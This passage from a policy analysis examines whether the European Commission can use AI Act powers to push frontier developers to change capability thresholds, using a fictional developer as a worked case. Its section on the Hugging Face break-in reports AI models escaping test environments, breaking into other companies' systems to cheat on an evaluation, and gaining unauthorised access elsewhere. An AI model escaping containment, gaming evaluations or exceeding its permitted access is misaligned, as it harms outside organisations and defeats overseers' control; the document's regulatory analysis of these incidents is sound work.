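Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was to improve security and alignment (making sure a model does what its developers intend), and no particular incident had prompted it. The Code would require such a delay if the company judged a model's risk unacceptable, but Amodei didn't give that as the reason.

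On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. The Code instead requires separate tiers for each danger. Like the December 2024 draft, though, the proposal would have companies measure themselves on a shared scale.

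EU rules aren't among the reported reasons for either decision, and neither decision matches an EU requirement. The EU's investigation of both companies may have added to the pressure on them, but so may American politics and their own employees' concerns. Neither announcement therefore counts as evidence that the EU slowed a developer down.

### The likely cause of each change

| Observed change | Possible causes | What timing and stated reasons support |
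|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and xAI add harmful manipulation | The Code; the companies' own concerns | The EU, fairly strongly. California's law doesn't cover it, both companies added it after signing, and xAI credits the Code |
| Google adds harmful manipulation | The Code; Google's own research | The EU is plausible. Google added it within two months of signing but credited outside experts and "evolving best practices" |
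| OpenAI turns High and Critical into Tiers 2 and 3 | The Code | The EU, for the format. The thresholds barely changed |
| OpenAI lowers its figures for severe harm | California | California. The figures match its law and don't appear in the Code |
| OpenAI adds loss-of-control tiers | The Code; California; better models | Both laws. OpenAI's definition combines their wording |
| Google adds a lower level for weapons | The Code; California; Google's own judgement | Unclear. The change followed both the Code and SB 53, and Google hasn't tied it to either |
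| Google recommends stronger security | The Code; a growing risk of theft | The EU is plausible, because the Code names much the same attackers |
| Anthropic publishes a compliance framework that covers cyberattacks | California; the Code | Mainly California, which Anthropic named and whose deadline it met |
| Anthropic loosens its voluntary policy | Competition; doubts about acting alone | Competition, by Anthropic's own account. The Code didn't prevent it |
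| xAI removes its published figures | The Code's rule that tiers rest on capabilities; a wish to disclose less | Unclear. The change came with the move to the Code, which didn't require xAI to drop them |
| Meta expands its framework | Better models; California; preparing for questions from the Commission | Unclear. Meta refused to sign the Code |
| OpenAI delays Astra | Its own 2025 cyber threshold; the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's own policy. It didn't mention the EU |
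| Anthropic delays training; OpenAI proposes shared limits | Security and alignment concerns; political pressure | The companies' own reasons. No reported link to the EU |

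## Can the Commission make a developer move a threshold?

Developers rewrote most of their frameworks before the European Commission could penalize them for keeping the old versions. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require safeguards, take a model off the European market and fine its provider. None of these powers covers capability thresholds explicitly. To make a company move one, the Commission has to show that the company has broken a duty or left a serious risk unaddressed.

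### The powers in force

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, directly or through independent experts | None |
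| Measures (Article 93) | Request safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work. A company can answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing to answer is itself grounds for a fine.

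Article 92, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission evaluate a company's model if the company's answers don't settle whether it complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024) lets the AI Office use independent experts for the testing. But under the AI Act, the Commission can inspect a company's offices or interview its staff only when it takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on sale. The law firm Orrick (2024) contrasts this with the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act, which give the Commission wider powers.

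The two limits on fines are equal for a developer with a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Suppose the AI Office wants that developer to add a safeguard that costs €30 million a year. If the developer cared only about money, it would add the safeguard once it put the chance of a maximum fine that year above 5%. Losing access to the EU market could cost more. If the developer earns €800 million a year there, nine months without access would cost as much as the maximum fine.

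### How the AI Office could contest a tier

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has adopted the high version of its biological tiers. Its safeguards start only when a model makes novices five times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. Its new model makes them 2.5 times as likely, so Larkfield sells it in the EU without biological filters.

The AI Office would probably start with the "structured dialogue" that Article 91 allows before any formal request, and ask why Larkfield chose five rather than two. If Larkfield gave little justification, the Office could formally request the study's raw data, the scenarios behind the tier and any internal record of the decision.

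Next, it could hire experts to repeat the study with 200 people in each group instead of 50. If the success rates were again 30% with the model and 12% without, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between them would narrow from 1.1–5.9 to 1.6–3.8. The experts would then have good evidence that the model helps novices but hasn't reached Larkfield's tier. A better test can show whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the AI Office would still need an argument about where the threshold should be.

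The Commission could challenge Larkfield's reasoning. As a signatory to the Code, Larkfield has to justify its tiers and apply a safety margin, so a missing justification would be easy to prove. But Larkfield could fix this by writing a better justification for the same tier.

Or the office could argue that the model itself poses a risk that Larkfield has to reduce. In the 2024 text, Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation measures when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission can meet that test without a legal limit on acceptable risk, but it needs evidence that the model gives novices substantial help, that the help matters for real weapons and not just for the laboratory task, and that a successful attack could cause large-scale harm. It would also have to show that filters are a proportionate response.

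The missing risk limit matters more if the Commission wants to fine Larkfield for what it has already done. The Commission would have to show that Larkfield broke Article 55, intentionally or negligently, by releasing the model without filters. Larkfield would reply that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much risk is too much. The Commission would avoid this argument by requiring a safeguard first, because ignoring a requested measure is a separate ground for a fine and is much easier to prove.

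However, the Commission probably can't skip the evaluation. Another part of Article 93 covers measures to make a company comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but that part doesn't mention Article 55. For a new biological safeguard, the Commission would therefore most likely have to rely on the part that requires an evaluation.

If the Commission won, Larkfield would have to add filters to one model, but its published tier could still begin at five. The public would get the safeguard that a lower tier would have triggered. Larkfield might then lower the tier anyway to avoid the same dispute over its next model.

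A settlement could change the tier more directly. Under Article 93, a company can offer commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Larkfield could offer to start its safeguards at twofold help, a threshold the Commission might struggle to impose. This seems the most likely way for the Commission to move a threshold. Outsiders might see only a new version of the framework.

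Larkfield could resist in several ways. Orrick notes that it has a right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure, except in an emergency. It could argue again that the laboratory task is easier than making a weapon, and it could challenge a fine in court. It could also withdraw the model and launch a slightly different one. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that providers can say they have fixed the problem or moved to another model.

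If a company refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, the AI Office would have to base any case against it on the risk alone. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it included harmful manipulation among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Meta's framework does not cover harmful manipulation.

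### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He took the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

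A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). AFP described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel that the questions to the most advanced developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. The Code is fairly specific in these areas, so the AI Office can compare a company's answers with the text. Virkkunen didn't mention risk tiers or acceptance criteria among the topics.

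By October, the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by AI systems that had got out of control, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Press reports called this an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's account, notes that the account describes requests for information and mentions no finding that either company broke the law.

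The Commission contacted both companies again in November. According to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

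The question about risk assessments is the closest the Commission is known to have come to asking about thresholds. If OpenAI had lowered a tier after an incident, a complete answer would have to include that change. But the answers are confidential, and a company could also reply that it had improved its tests without changing its tiers.

As of early December 2026, no public source reports a later step, such as a model evaluation, a required safeguard or a fine, or shows a developer moving a capability threshold because the Commission asked it to. Four months is a short time for a legal case, so this is weak evidence about what the Commission will eventually do. But it means that only the threat of enforcement, not its use, can have influenced developers so far.

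### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did so to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. The incident involved two of the four specified systemic risks, loss of control and cyber offence, and affected customers in the EU.

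The escape happened during a test, which is a difficulty for the Commission because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He thinks its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

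An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower reading of the exemption, which Bot Mutiny also reports. The official said the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is hard to fit to the wording of the Act, though it is appealing because people outside a laboratory never agreed to take part in its experiments. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. OpenAI didn't offer the escaped models to anyone in Europe when they reached Hugging Face. Article 2 does keep "testing in real world conditions" within the Act, but the Act defines this as testing an AI system for its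 intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accident well.

The Commission's second argument is based on duties during development. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code similarly requires signatories to judge a model's risk acceptable before they develop it further and before they sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed to reassess risks after serious incidents.

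This doesn't fully answer Scannell. The Code creates no obligations of its own, so it can't extend the Act to tests that the Act leaves out. The lifecycle duties are also easiest to apply to a model that later goes on sale in the EU. If a developer tested a model, lost control of it and then scrapped it, the Commission would have only the escape as a basis for applying the Act.

The facts may also differ between the two models. Stan identifies one as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, but Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. If a version of Sol was already on sale in Europe in July, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exemption for pre-release work.

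#### Using the break-in to question a threshold

The AI Office could avoid much of this dispute by asking about OpenAI's framework instead of the test. The framework also applies to OpenAI's other models on the European market. The office could ask which loss-of-control tier the two models had reached when they broke out.

A model that got caught breaking into another company might still count as Tier 1, which carries no particular safeguard, because Tier 2 seems to require reliable evasion. If OpenAI classified the model as Tier 1, the AI Office could argue that Tier 2 starts too late, because a model below it had already attacked another company. OpenAI might reply that its test environment was at fault and that the right remedy is better containment. Both could be true, and the Code would then give the office grounds to ask for a review of the framework as well as stronger containment.

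This would be a stronger case than the one against Larkfield, since the office could point to an actual attack instead of a laboratory study. There is no public evidence that the office has made this argument.

An earlier incident suggests that the Commission already treats some accidents in testing as covered by the Act. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code in the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit a report the Act required. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone in May, and it has announced no penalty since.

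Other developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic said in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. The AI Office will therefore need to decide how it interprets the exemption, whatever happens in OpenAI's case.

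Pandit suggested to Soares that regulators should specify which safeguards they could require, which might include limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. A rule like this would change how a company runs its tests in California, because the company can't contain a model only for Europeans. The rule would still be a safeguard and not a threshold, unless the AI Office also specified the level of ability at which the limits should begin.

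### Staff and political will

The AI Office's safety unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the number at about 40 by late September. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had wanted 100.

The unit has forty people, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. If 5 to 15 providers have systemic-risk models, that is about three to eight people for each of those providers. But contesting a single tier could take biologists, security specialists, statisticians and lawyers, and repeating Larkfield's study would require 400 volunteers. The office can hire outside experts, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as Mätzler reports.

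AI agents add to the workload. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act divides enforcement between the AI Office and national market surveillance authorities, and that agents blur this division because they combine a model with other software. They expect this to delay intervention in some cases, and they doubt that governments can easily pay for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents.

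Members of the European Parliament have criticised the Commission's performance more than its powers. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can already access models, require mitigation and recall dangerous models. He wants the Commission to give the AI Office the political backing, money and expertise to act immediately.

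Political backing is uncertain. The New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. Worries about competitiveness have already slowed the Act's implementation. They apply especially to thresholds, since a safeguard that starts earlier may make a model less useful to European businesses.

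American opposition adds to the pressure on the Commission. According to Uuk, Virkkunen acknowledged in the autumn that Washington opposes international AI regulation because it believes regulation would harm innovation. The EU renewed its push for a global pact in November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The dispute is about a global agreement rather than enforcement of the Act, and Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. But nearly all the developers concerned are American, so the Commission may hesitate to recall one of their models while it seeks Washington's agreement.

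The Commission says in its defence that it has the powers it needs and has begun to use them. When asked in September about a proposal to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Virkkunen has said the Commission will take all necessary steps to make companies comply. The Commission also has a fair procedural reason to start with questions, because a weak first case could end in a court ruling that narrows the Act for everyone.

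The defence is convincing for security and for models already on sale, where the duties are clear enough to enforce. It is less convincing for accidents during testing, where lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Commission can require safeguards, but it has no official standard for the threshold at which they should start.

### Checking what companies report

The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the AI Office also depends too heavily on companies' word. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, they wrote that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about compute use and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of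 the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

A company with strict tiers could still avoid its own safeguards by testing its model badly, so a regulator that can't check the test results can't be sure the tiers will trigger safeguards when they should.

Test results are easier to check than compute figures. The AI Office or its experts can rerun a test if they have access to the model and the company supplies the prompts, tools and budgets it used. To check compute, they have to rely on the company's records, because the training is over. Officials can demand those records, but without a general power of inspection they would have trouble finding out if some were missing. Fines for misleading answers deter a company only if it thinks it might be caught.

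Employees could help fill this gap. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. Such channels seem to be needed. At their October meeting with Virkkunen, the scientific panel's experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

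Verification would mainly help the Commission enforce the thresholds companies already have, but it could also affect where companies set them. Once the AI Office had its own results for several companies' models, it could see when two equally capable models were in different tiers and ask the more lenient company to explain why.

### Turning vague terms into expectations

The Commission could also influence thresholds without bringing a case, by explaining what the Code's general terms require. In October 2026, it published a study that does this for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

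The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification. This measure requires a company to allocate four responsibilities and describe the allocation in its safety framework: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The study also covers the money, staff, information and computing power that the people responsible need, and how a company can encourage a healthy attitude to risk. It compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries, then gives companies priorities and, for Measure 8.1, a detailed checklist. The study is much more useful to an official than the commitment alone, because the European Commission can now go through a framework and ask about each missing item.

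The study, like the Commission's workshop report on independent evaluators, is about how a company makes decisions about risk. Neither covers how much risk the company may accept, so they probably have little direct effect on thresholds.

A study of the Code's rules on risk tiers could have more effect. It might involve asking a company to name the attack scenario behind each tier, show how it calculated its safety margin and explain why its safeguards start later than a competitor's. These questions would fit the current Code and make an arbitrary tier harder to defend.

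Setting a level would be harder. Other industries have long experience of dividing responsibility for risk, and an AI company can copy much of what they do. Their numerical risk limits are harder to transfer because they are based on accident records, which AI researchers lack. A study could still recommend a provisional level, such as requiring filters once a model doubles a novice's chance of success, and invite companies to justify departures from it.

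A published study doesn't bind anyone, and officials could ignore it. But if the AI Office adopted a study's recommended starting point for safeguards as guidance, Larkfield could no longer argue that nobody had told it when to begin them.
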